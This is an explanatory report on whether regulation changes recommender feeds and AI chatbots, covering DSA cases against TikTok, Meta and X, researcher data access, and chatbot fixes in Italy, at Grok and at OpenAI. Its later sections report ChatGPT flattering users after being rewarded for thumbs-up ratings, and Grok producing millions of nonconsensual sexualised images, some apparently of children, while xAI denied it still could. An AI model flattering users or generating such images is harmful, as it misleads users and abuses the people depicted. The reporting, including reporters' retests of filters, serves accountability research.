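Reducing the weight on viewing time would change the objective, but the effect would depend on what TikTok replaced it with. If the model were trained to predict likes instead, people who like sad videos would still get more of them. And if TikTok kept time spent as a guardrail metric, it would probably reject any new formula that reduced viewing by much.

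TikTok rejected the February findings outright. The companies have a reasonable legal argument, since Article 35 leaves them a choice of measures and no article prohibits infinite scroll. The Commission can answer that the law's preamble mentions interface design that may stimulate "behavioural addictions", but a preamble only helps to interpret the law, and a court would still have to decide whether a less drastic measure would be enough. The Commission's case is easier to prove on risk assessment than on remedies. It can use documents to show that a company never studied night-time use, but to show that a particular feed causes compulsion, it needs evidence of what users would have done with a different feed.

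All three findings are preliminary, and none appears to have led to a final decision or a binding commitment by early December 2026. The two-click reporting process that Meta agreed to in November belongs to a separate part of its case and does not change the feed.

### A settlement with hard limits

American states have moved faster against Meta, through litigation. ABC13 Houston's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that 52 attorneys general joined the August 2026 settlement, which requires Meta to pay billions of dollars and introduce night-time blocks. *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired* (Shahid, 2026) lists the main terms. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can change. They cannot use the apps between midnight and 6am, get no push notifications during school hours, and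 can choose a non-personalised feed.

The daily limit should have more effect than TikTok's reminder, because a teenager can't dismiss it by typing 1234. If teenagers used Instagram as much as they used TikTok in the earlier figures, the average user, at 107 minutes a day, would fall just below the limit. A teenager at the 90th percentile, at 242 minutes, would lose half of that time. The heaviest users would therefore face a far larger cut than the 5% TikTok was prepared to accept, though some would move to other apps or claim to be adults.

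For the first two hours, however, Meta can rank the feed as before. The terms make a non-personalised feed optional, and the earlier take-up figures suggest that few teenagers will choose it. Shahid, a legal fellow at the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, disputes the popular comparison with the 1998 tobacco settlement, partly because Meta's algorithms, unlike cigarettes, keep changing and draw on users' data. A limit on hours has the advantage of applying however the algorithm changes, but it doesn't restrict what the algorithm shows within those hours.

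### Why housing ads were easier to change

VRS had a measurable outcome, a numerical target, an outside verifier and a penalty for refusing, but these four features did not contribute equally.

Meta's fine was only $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed and about half a minute of its 2022 revenue. Missing a target carried no automatic fine. Meta would have had to explain the failure and say how it would fix it, and the parties had to wait for two failures in a row before starting the process that might end in court. The threat of a lawsuit, which the government could revive if Meta's system was not good enough, put more pressure on Meta than these penalties did. TikTok likewise gave up its rewards within two days of hearing that the Commission might suspend them.

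The numerical target probably mattered more. An order without one can lead to years of argument over whether a company has complied. In 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and ordered it to treat rivals equally. The Commission left the method to Google, which changed its display of results to let rivals bid for places in its shopping box. Rivals kept complaining that they had not recovered their traffic, and there was no agreed figure for judging whether Google had complied.

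The change also cost Meta little, because housing ads are a small part of its business and advertisers bore much of the cost by paying more for each person reached. A platform that ranked its main feed less by engagement would bear the cost itself. Kalra's random feed cut viewing time by 35%, and even a fraction of that drop would be a serious loss to a company that sells advertising. A penalty large enough to change housing ads might therefore be far too small to make a platform change how it ranks its feed.

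The DSA already provides some of what a similar remedy would need. If the Commission finds in a final decision that a platform has failed to reduce systemic risks, Article 75 requires the platform to draw up an action plan that includes independent audits of whether it has carried the plan out. The law also allows large fines and daily penalties for delay, but it does not specify which metric should change or by how much.

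The Commission could set a numerical target for rabbit holes, much as the housing settlement did. For example, the baseline could be the share of videos about sadness or isolation in TikTok's non-profiled feed. If that were 2%, to use invented numbers, TikTok might have to keep the share below 10% for at least 95% of minors' accounts. Someone would have to decide which videos count. Some teenagers also have good reasons to look for videos about grief, so they might need a way to ask for more.

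Such a rule would also need to avoid the gap that Imana and colleagues found in the housing targets. TikTok could meet a 95% target while leaving the worst-affected 5% of accounts unchanged, and those accounts may belong to the teenagers the rule is supposed to protect. A ceiling on the share in any minor's feed, with exceptions for those who ask, would protect them better than a target for most accounts.

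## Can outside researchers tell whether a system has changed?

A cap on sad videos in teenagers' feeds would only work if somebody outside TikTok could check it. Measuring the share of such videos is hard, and outsiders would also need to know why the share changed, because feeds change all the time for reasons unrelated to regulation.

### Why before and after is not enough

A hypothetical platform gives French users a more visible switch for turning off the personalised feed. The prevalence of harmful videos in France falls from 2% in the three months before the change to 1.5% in the three months after, so the platform announces that the switch has cut harmful viewing by a quarter.

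But during those months engineers also updated the ranking model, a violent news story faded, and many older people joined. Any of these could have lowered the figure. Users in Belgium, who kept the old menu, serve as a comparison group that helps separate these effects from the effect of the switch.

| Country | Before | After | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, new switch | 2.0% | 1.5% | −0.5 |
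| Belgium, old menu | 2.2% | 1.8% | −0.4 |

effect of the switch ≈ −0.5 − (−0.4) = −0.1 percentage points

On this estimate, the switch caused a fifth of the fall. The method, known as difference-in-differences, assumes that France and Belgium would have changed by the same amount without the switch. A French election could easily make that assumption false. If the platform makes the switch in one country at a time, researchers can repeat the comparison at each launch. An election might coincide with one launch, but similar events are unlikely to coincide with all of them.

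A random holdout is better still. The platform randomly picks 5% of French users and leaves them with the old menu. They see the same news and get the same model updates as everyone else, so any difference larger than chance would produce comes from the switch. However, if the model learns from people who use the switch and then changes everyone's recommendations, the holdout's feed changes too, and the comparison misses that part of the effect.

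A platform that withheld a compulsory control from 5% of its users would also be breaking the law. It could instead give everyone the control and show a random half a reminder about it. If the reminder raised take-up from 1% to 3% and lowered that half's total use by 0.7%, the extra people who used the control would have cut their use by about 35% on average (0.7 ÷ 2), assuming they would otherwise have used the platform as much as the average user.

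Regulation doesn't always leave a good comparison group. The largest platforms had to offer a feed not based on profiling throughout the EU at the same time, so no member state can serve as a comparison. Meta's settlement with the American states may provide one. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that the British government expects similar protections for teenagers in the UK. If these arrive some months after the American ones, British teenagers could serve as a comparison group in the meantime. Boutopoulou asks who will be able to check independently whether the measures work, given that X ended free access to its research interface in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, a year later.

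### What outsiders can see

| Evidence | What it can show | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | How the feed responds to one change in behaviour | Accounts are few and unlike real users |
| Data donated by users | What real people watched, often going back years | Volunteers aren't typical, and nobody controls what else changed |
| Browser extensions | Effects of a randomly assigned change on real users | Mostly limited to websites, while much viewing happens in phone apps |
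| Platforms' research interfaces | What people posted and how much attention it got | Not which users saw a post, or why |
| Experiments run with a platform | Effects on large random samples | The company decides what to allow and may change other things |
| Documents disclosed in court | The company's own tests and decisions | Lawyers choose the extracts, which may be old or redacted |

Test accounts are the best of these for finding out how a recommender reacts, because researchers can make two accounts differ in only one respect. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), issued by the EU's data protection authorities, advise platforms to stop collecting data to profile a user while the non-profiled feed is on. To test whether a platform does this, researchers could use an account to watch only cooking videos on that feed, then switch personalisation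 back on. If cooking videos filled the new feed at once, the platform had probably been profiling the user all along.

But test accounts can't show how much a change matters across the platform, because that depends on how many real users behave like each account. Data donated by users can help. Europeans have the right to request a copy of their data, including their viewing history, and can pass it on to researchers. The history often begins before the compliance change, so researchers can start a study afterwards and still have a baseline.

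Outside researchers can detect a drastic change with a modest study, but probably not the small changes that most opt-in controls cause, because detecting those requires a very large panel. In the earlier arithmetic, total use fell by 0.35% when one user in a hundred opted in to a random feed. If the standard deviation of people's time on the app is about equal to the average, reliably detecting that fall takes about 1.3 million people in each group, while detecting the 28% fall from a new default takes about 200 in each. Knowing how much each person used the app beforehand would reduce both numbers, but the first would still be far larger than Mozilla's panel of 22,722 YouTube users, which was unusually large.

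A platform can run a large enough experiment in an afternoon, but outsiders have to trust its account of the conditions. Meta's temporary ranking changes during the 2020 election study show how much that can matter. Court documents require less of this trust because the company didn't write them for publication. They revealed TikTok's test of its daily reminder, but only because of a faulty redaction.

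### Repeating the TikTok audits

Researchers can try to tell what has changed in a feed by auditing it with test accounts and repeating the audit a few years later. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies in Slovakia, took this approach in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*. They mainly repeated two audits of what makes TikTok's main feed more personal, one by Maximilian Boeker and Aleksandra Urman and the other by Karan Vombatkere and colleagues.

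The new study ran in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after Boeker and Urman's. It used pairs of new accounts on TikTok's website, each made up of a control and an account that differed in one respect, such as its country, how long it watched certain videos, or whether it liked videos or followed their creators. Each account was meant to scroll through 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart. The researchers compared the videos' hashtags to measure how similar the feeds were.

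| | Earlier audits | Mosnar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of feeds for accounts that behaved identically | 35% | About 10% |
| Strongest influence on the feed | Following a creator | Watching a video for longer |
| Effect of watching more than 75% of a video | Little extra | Strong if the account watched it four times over |
| Videos matching the account's interests | 30–50% | About 36% |

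The results agree only in the last row. A regulator who compared the two sets of results might conclude that the DSA, which took effect between them, had made TikTok give less weight to whom people follow.

In an experiment by Mosnar and colleagues, likes and follows seemed to have less influence on TikTok's recommendations than before, but the recommender may never have received them. When the researchers later requested their accounts' data from TikTok, the viewing histories were almost complete, but most accounts had no record of their likes and follows. The same was true of ordinary accounts that used only the website, while likes and follows made in the phone app were recorded as normal. The apparent loss of influence is therefore not good evidence that TikTok changed its recommender.

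The earlier work had problems too. In some of its tests, accounts spent less time watching the videos they were supposed to like than watching other videos. One team's code was incomplete, and the other's was no longer online. Without the original videos, nobody can distinguish a change in the algorithm from a change in what people posted.

The fall in similarity from 35% to 10% is also less certain than it looks. In the location tests, Mosnar and colleagues report similarities of 25–38% among control accounts, which were all in the United States and behaved identically. That range includes the older figure of 35%. The results also depend on how similarity is measured. By the stricter measure, the feeds of accounts in other countries were mostly about a tenth as similar as those of the American controls. By a looser measure, which counted two videos as similar if they shared any hashtag,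 similarity was about 65% for accounts in other countries and 80–90% for the controls.

One result from the study shows why a comparison group is essential. TikTok tends to show people less popular videos as it learns their tastes, so a fall in popularity can be a sign of personalisation. In accounts that watched videos on chosen subjects for longer, the last 125 videos were on average 70% less popular than the first 125. Popularity also fell by 64% in the control accounts, which watched every video for the same proportion of its length. Without that control, the 70% fall would have looked like a strong effect of the longer watching.

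The researchers ran some of the tests twice within a short period and got much the same results, so the method is consistent over weeks, though not necessarily over years. They recommend auditing continuously, on several platforms and with more realistic accounts. Judging a compliance change this way would mean running the same code before and after it, preferably in one country that gets the change and one that doesn't, and keeping the videos.

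Checking for changes from outside takes money and some tolerance from the platform. Repeating the audits took about nine person-months of work. TikTok's website changed several times during the study, and TikTok banned 20 of roughly 40 accounts. In Italy it banned them so quickly that the researchers had to give up. Faulty proxy servers (the services that made accounts appear to be in a chosen country) may have caused the bans, and platforms have good reason to ban fake accounts that spread propaganda.

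Exempting researchers' accounts would prevent the bans, but a platform that knew which accounts belonged to auditors could show them a cleaner feed. Volkswagen did something similar when it programmed its diesel cars to emit less during official tests.

### Access under Article 40

Researchers could avoid some of these difficulties if platforms had to hand over their own records. Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to request data. Under Article 40(12), they apply directly to the platform for public data, such as posts and the number of likes. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can obtain data the public can't see. According to Ohme and Seiling's *Finally, Access* (2026), this includes moderation records and logs of what people were shown. The European Commission's *FAQs DSA data access researchers* (2025) confirms that research can assess whether platforms' measures against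 systemic risks are adequate and what impact they have, which is the evidence the yearly audits lack.

Access to public data has improved, though unevenly. *Open Sesame?* (Klinger, Ohme and Seiling, 2026) reports that TikTok accepted 34% of applications in the second half of 2024 and 76% in the first half of 2025. YouTube's rate rose from 33% to 61%. *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (Bruns, 2026) reports that X rejected about three-quarters of the applications that researchers reported to a Berlin-based tracking project. Researchers waited an average of 69 days for a decision from X and 32 days for one from TikTok, but these averages come from only 17 and 13 applications.

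Acceptance doesn't guarantee good data. Researchers have repeatedly found gaps when comparing the data platforms supplied with what they could collect themselves from public pages. Even complete public data would be of limited use for judging a non-profiled feed, because it may show how many views a video received but not how many came from each feed.

The route to non-public data opened at the end of October 2025. Researchers apply through an EU portal, and the regulator in the country where the platform is based makes the decision. For most large platforms this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven criteria:

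- The researcher belongs to a research organisation.
- The researcher is independent of commercial interests.
- The application discloses who is funding the research.
- The researcher can keep the data secure and confidential.
- The project needs the data and the period requested, and the request is proportionate.
- The project will contribute to understanding systemic risks in the EU and assessing measures against them.
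- The researcher will publish the results free of charge.

The regulator has 80 working days to check the application and write a formal request to the platform. As Tech Policy Press' *Time to Deliver* explains, the platform can then ask for amendments, which may take up to 30 days, and for mediation. It can't simply refuse, according to Klinger and colleagues. If the data is unavailable or too sensitive to release, the platform has to propose an alternative.

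### Forty-nine applications

By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications for data access and were still assessing them (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). At about the same time, a Commission official said that nobody had yet obtained any data (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). No applications had been approved by mid-September, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, cited in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). There still appear to have been no approvals by early December, and there seems to be no official total of refusals.

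Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their own team's refusal in *If at first you don't succeed*. On 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, the team applied for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. It was refused on 19 February 2026 because the application failed five of the seven criteria. Although its members worked full time at Dutch universities, the team hadn't proved that they were vetted researchers, because it had sent documents in a language the Irish regulator doesn't accept.

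Goanta and Iamnitchi largely blame themselves. They had treated the application like a grant proposal, when it was a legal request that a platform might challenge in court. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. They also applied before the regulators had published much guidance, so the first refusals may be a poor guide to how the system will work once everyone has learned the rules.

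Other obstacles will probably last longer. Applicants must show that they have funding, but funders often want to know that the data will be available before they commit money. Applicants also have to describe data they have never seen. The DSA requires platforms to publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Klinger and colleagues found that few contained useful information, and the best example they found came from XNXX, a pornography site.

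### X's fine, and the cases against Meta and TikTok

The Commission has enforced the rules on public data more actively. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. According to eucrim's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, the fine was for X's misleading blue checkmarks, inadequate advertising archive and obstruction of researchers. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* attributes €40 million of the fine to the obstruction of researchers.

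X had interpreted eligibility too narrowly, handled applications badly, set very low quotas and prohibited researchers from collecting public data themselves. The decision could also help researchers studying other platforms. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* explains that a platform can't use high prices to restrict research, reject researchers because of where they work or live, or ban automated collection in its terms of service. The limit on what the terms can ban matters for test accounts, which usually break them.

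X, its parent company and Elon Musk each appealed to the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. X argues, among other things, that the Commission read duties into Article 40(12) that aren't there (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-120/26*, 2026). X also had to submit a plan for fixing its researcher access, and the Commission accepted the plan in July (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026).

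Researchers have also gone to court to get data. The day after X filed its appeal, a Berlin court ordered the company to give Democracy Reporting International, a research and advocacy group, public data for a study of risks before Hungary's election. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that the order ran until the end of June and ruled out any quota. This win may be hard to repeat elsewhere because, as Peers notes, the EU's courts haven't yet clarified whether private parties can enforce the DSA alongside the Commission.

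The cases against Meta and TikTok have moved more slowly. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that both companies put researchers through burdensome procedures and often left them with partial or unreliable public data. Slaughter and May report that Meta denied any breach and said it had already improved its data access tools. Meta's binding commitments of November 2026 cover appeals and the reporting of illegal content. The Commission doesn't appear to have made a final decision on data access at either company.

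### A question nobody has tested directly

No outside researcher had received non-public data under Article 40 by mid-September 2026, so none could have used it to measure the effect of a DSA compliance change. No study using the public-data route seems to have measured such an effect either. There has therefore been no direct test of whether these changes alter what a platform's system does across all its users.

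The experiments with volunteers on TikTok and other platforms come closest, but they estimate how a different feed affects the people given one, not how total viewing or the prevalence of harmful videos changed after the platform introduced the option. The platforms could measure those changes from their own records, and may already have done so. According to Bruns, researchers have asked for the results of the tests that platforms constantly run on new features. Those results would be especially valuable because the tests normally include a randomly chosen comparison group.

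### Privacy, security and trade secrets

Platforms have serious reasons to be careful with this data. A viewing history can reveal someone's illness, religion or sexuality, even with the name removed. The developer who passed Facebook users' data to Cambridge Analytica was an academic at the University of Cambridge. TikTok argues that loosening its safeguards for researchers could conflict with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and has asked regulators to explain how to comply with both the GDPR and the rules on researcher access.

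Platforms also told the Commission that researchers couldn't be trusted with sensitive data and should be accountable for mishandling it. According to Bruns's notes, the same companies regularly sell data to customers. This inconsistency is a fair criticism, but it doesn't make a leak less harmful.

The DSA's main answer is to put a regulator between the researcher and the platform. The regulator checks the security arrangements and, according to the Council of the European Union's text of the detailed rules, decides how the researcher gets access. It could, for instance, let a team analyse records on a secure computer and take away only the results. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept the need for strict safeguards, even after being refused access themselves. Britain has no equivalent of Article 40 in operation, but an expert taskforce has proposed steps towards a more secure system of access (Gardener,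 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

Concerns about security and trade secrets are harder to judge from outside. Detailed knowledge of a ranking formula could help spammers exploit it or competitors copy it. The DSA therefore lets platforms ask for a data request to be amended, but a company could use the same procedure to delay embarrassing research. A platform that thinks a researcher isn't entitled to any data may also be able to appeal in Ireland, according to a law firm's briefing on Mondaq.

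To judge a compliance change, however, researchers rarely need the formula or anyone's viewing history. They could start with daily totals of viewing time and harmful views, by country and type of feed, from a few months before the change to a few months after. A platform could add a little random noise to the smallest totals, as Meta does when it estimates the race of people who see housing ads. These totals would not identify anyone or reveal anything about the model's code. They might show that a control had no measurable effect, which could embarrass the company, but it would struggle to justify withholding that result as a trade secret.

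## What have AI developers changed under regulatory pressure, and did the models change?

Outsiders can check a chatbot more easily than a recommendation feed. To check whether TikTok still recommends sad videos, a researcher needs accounts with a viewing history, but anyone can send a chatbot the same request before and after a change and compare the answers. Journalists and campaigners have done this with some of the fixes AI developers made under pressure from regulators and courts.

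### The layers of an AI product

A chatbot's answers come mainly from its weights, the billions of numbers that the developer sets in training. Late in training, the developer adjusts the weights so that the model produces answers that people or other models rate highly. Those ratings are the objective, so retraining is a change at the deepest of the four levels. The developer then adds other software around the weights.

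| Layer | What it does | Whom a change reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Produce the answer | Everyone using that version of the model, in any app |
| System instructions | Tell the model how to behave, in text placed before each conversation | Everyone using that app |
| Input and output filters | Check requests and answers, and block some of them | Everyone whose requests pass through the filter |
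| Account settings | Limit features by age, country, subscription or parental choice | Accounts with that setting |

Suppose a developer adds a filter to its phone app that blocks requests to undress people in photos. The model can still produce such images. If the developer's website uses the same model without the filter, the same request will produce the picture there. Other companies may pay to build their own products on the model, usually with their own system instructions. And if the developer publishes the weights for download, users can run them without any of the developer's filters.

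Retraining changes a model's answers however people access it, but only in the new version, and it takes longer than editing the system instructions. In April 2025, after an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI first edited the system instructions as a quick fix, then went back to an earlier version of the model, which no regulator had asked it to do. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had begun rewarding the model for users' thumbs-up ratings, which may have weakened the training signal that had limited flattery.

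### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, responded with an emergency ban, according to PPC Land's *How Europe’s AI privacy rules are being gamed*. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, and in April the Garante said it would lift the ban if OpenAI explained how it used personal data, let people object to that use, and kept young children out.

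The service returned on 28 April. OpenAI had published a notice about training data and added a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. Italian users had to click a button to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent. These were all interface changes. The form could affect later models by keeping some data out of training. The effect depends on how many people use the form, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a figure.

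One of the Garante's demands did concern the model's output. The regulator wanted people to be able to correct false statements ChatGPT made about them. OpenAI replied that this was technically impossible for the time being and offered to delete the information instead. The Garante let the service return anyway.

The notice was still a reasonable remedy for part of the complaint. If a company has failed to tell people how it uses their data, telling them fixes that failure, whether or not the chatbot's answers change. The ban was also easy to get around. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, 2023) found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for evading blocks rose.

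The Garante continued its investigation and announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI in December 2024. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported that the Garante found OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis". The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media, according to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025). A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) explains that the court ruled only on jurisdiction and never examined the alleged breaches.

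Even if the decision had survived, it would not have changed the model. The Garante objected to how OpenAI trained it, but the penalty was a fine and a publicity campaign. Regulators have sometimes gone further. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete the facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent.

### Grok's sexualised images

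In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photos. Grok has an account on X that replies in public, so a user could reply to a woman's post and ask for a picture of her in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Counting more broadly, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January, or roughly 190 a minute, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children.

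*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that users didn't need to trick the system because simple requests were enough. AI Forensics, the European non-profit behind the report, collected 20,000 of the account's images and found that 53% showed people in minimal attire.

France opened an investigation on 2 January, and on 8 January the European Commission told X to keep all its internal documents about Grok. X introduced its first restriction on 9 January. Britain then opened an investigation, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. X announced further restrictions on 14 January, the same day California opened an investigation.

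| Date in 2026 | Restriction | Layer | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Only paying users can make images through Grok on X | Account setting | Anyone could still make them free in the separate Grok app |
| 14 January | Grok's X account stops editing real people into revealing clothing | Probably a filter | The app and website still undressed a male reporter |
| 14 January | Further limits in countries where such images are illegal | Account setting, by location | Reporters in Britain and the US still obtained images |
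| 20 January | Safeguards that xAI later described in court as stringent | Includes input filters | Campaigners made a sexualised video of a real person on 9 March |

Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported the gap in the first restriction on the day X imposed it. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reported that the male reporter, who worked for The Verge, also succeeded through the chatbot window on X, and that the website didn't require an account.

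The most systematic retest appeared in Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine reporters uploaded clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked Grok to put the subjects in sexual or humiliating poses, often adding that the person had not consented or was vulnerable. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the full results, in which Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) at the end of the month. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The second round took place a week after the date xAI later gave for its stringent safeguards.

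ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused all of the reporters' near-identical requests, so refusing was technically feasible. When Grok did not comply, it sometimes gave no reply, returned a generic error or drew a different, apparently invented person. It called the request inappropriate only seven times. These mixed responses suggest filters that catch some requests and miss others, though a partly retrained model might also behave unevenly. X and xAI did not answer the reporters' questions about what they had changed.

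### How much did the restrictions on X achieve?

The restrictions on X probably prevented a good deal of harm, even if the model stayed the same. AI Forensics found that the share of the account's images showing minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. The number of images probably fell too, because verified users had made only 22% of them before the paywall. If those users carried on as before and nobody else subscribed, the account would have produced 22 images for every 100 it produced earlier, and about two would have shown minimal attire, compared with 53 before. That would be a fall of about 96%.

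This calculation favors X, because some people may have subscribed to keep the feature. AI Forensics also took its second sample on or before the day X announced the ban on editing images of real people, so the fall may reflect the paywall, filters X had already switched on, or users losing interest. Still, a woman whose photo was on X did not have to find a setting or report anything to benefit from the restrictions.

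The restrictions also reduced public humiliation. AI Forensics found that 95% of the posts calling on Grok were replies to other people, which put many of the pictures in front of the victim and her followers. Someone who makes such an image in a private app can still share it, but sharing takes an extra step.

Some users will go elsewhere. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) studied a section of the forum 4chan where people ask others to make sexual images, many of them with AI. It used comparable data to build a synthetic control, an estimate of how many posts there would have been otherwise. Posts rose above that estimate after the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, a law against such images, in April 2025. A long outage at 4chan had ended only days earlier, so part of the rise may have come from users returning. People who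 make these requests on 4chan are also probably more determined than those who typed a one-line reply on X.

The total effect therefore depends on where people were making sexualised images with Grok and whether they switched after the change. xAI has not published the real split, but suppose 80% of the images came from the X account and 20% from the app and website. An 80% fall on X would cut the total by 64% if nobody switched, but by only 32% if half of the blocked images were made on the app or website instead. AI Forensics and Wired found that images from the app and website were far more explicit than those on X, so a simple count would overstate the improvement.

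### What the courts and regulators did next

A Dutch court case tested xAI's claims about its safeguards more directly than any regulator has. Offlimits, a centre against online sexual abuse, asked the Amsterdam District Court for an injunction. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* that on 9 March xAI and X firmly denied that Grok could still make sexualised images. The same day, Offlimits used Grok to make a sexualised video from a single photo of a real person.

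The court ruled for Offlimits on 26 March. According to *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026), the companies had relied partly on input filters but failed to show that their measures worked. The court banned digitally undressing Dutch residents without their consent and barred X from offering Grok while it could still be misused this way. It set a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

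This order concerns what Grok produces, and it lets the companies choose between retraining, better filters and removing the feature. It also makes them responsible for proving that their fix works. xAI had argued that making child abuse material with Grok was now impossible, but also that nobody could technically guarantee this. The second argument has some merit, since no developer can test every possible request. An order that set a maximum failure rate on an agreed set of requests would be easier to verify than a complete ban, but few courts would want to set an acceptable rate for images of child abuse.

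The ruling did not settle the matter in Britain, where an MP, Jess Asato, asked the High Court in July to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*).

Regulators have been slower. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened a case against X on 12 January and had not issued a provisional finding by mid-October. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes one fix so far. Ofcom discovered that, under certain conditions, accounts without a confirmed adult age could see pornography on X. X closed the gap immediately, and Ofcom set aside the part of its case about protecting children to concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom says the gap was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had led to the investigation.

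Britain's Online Safety Act may not cover every way of accessing a model. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that the Act excludes chatbots that let users talk only to the chatbot, don't search several websites and can't generate pornography. The Act might cover Grok's app because of the pornography condition, but many other standalone chatbots fall outside it.

The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, treats it as still undecided in early December. She points out that X never discussed Grok in its three annual risk assessments, although users could call on it in any conversation. X had rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. AI Forensics argues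 that the DSA does not currently cover Grok's own website and app, where the most explicit images were available.

Newer laws regulate the capability itself. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) reports that Minnesota banned apps and websites that create sexual images of people without their consent from 1 August 2026, and that xAI failed to block the law. An EU ban on such tools took effect in December. Such bans apply however the user reaches the model, which removes one advantage of moving a feature from a social network to a separate app. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs new rules when it has yet to enforce the existing ones.

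### ChatGPT and people in distress

OpenAI's response to complaints about vulnerable users included new settings and retraining. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. The attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about child safety the following month, and the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from several chatbot companies.

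OpenAI had already added a pop-up that suggests a break during long sessions. In September it introduced parental controls. A parent can link to a teenager's account, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive a warning if the system detects signs of acute distress. The teenager has to accept the link and can later remove it, but the parent is notified if they do.

OpenAI does not appear to have published how many families use the controls or how many people stop when the break reminder appears. Parental supervision on Instagram, which also depends on linking accounts, reached about one American teenager in 260. OpenAI later began estimating users' ages and automatically applying some protections to those who seemed to be under 18. Because this changes the default, it can protect teenagers whose parents have never opened the settings, if the age estimate is right.

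The retraining came in October 2025. According to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025), the company worked with more than 170 mental health clinicians to define good and bad answers in three areas, then trained the model to give more of the good ones. OpenAI measured the effect in three ways.

| Subject | Fall in undesirable answers in real use | Failures on difficult test conversations | Fall according to clinicians |
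|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 65% | 73% → 8% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 23% → 9% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 80% | 50% → 3% | 42% |

OpenAI measured the update's effects in three ways. It estimated how often ChatGPT's answers to real users broke its written definitions before and after the update. It also tested the old and new versions of GPT-5 on conversations chosen for their difficulty and graded the answers automatically. Finally, clinicians compared more than 1,800 answers from the new model and GPT-4o, an older model.

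All three measures improved, which is good evidence that the model changed. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the clinicians found a smaller fall in every area than the automated tests showed, and they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. They also used a different model for comparison, so their figures and the automated ones don't measure the same change.

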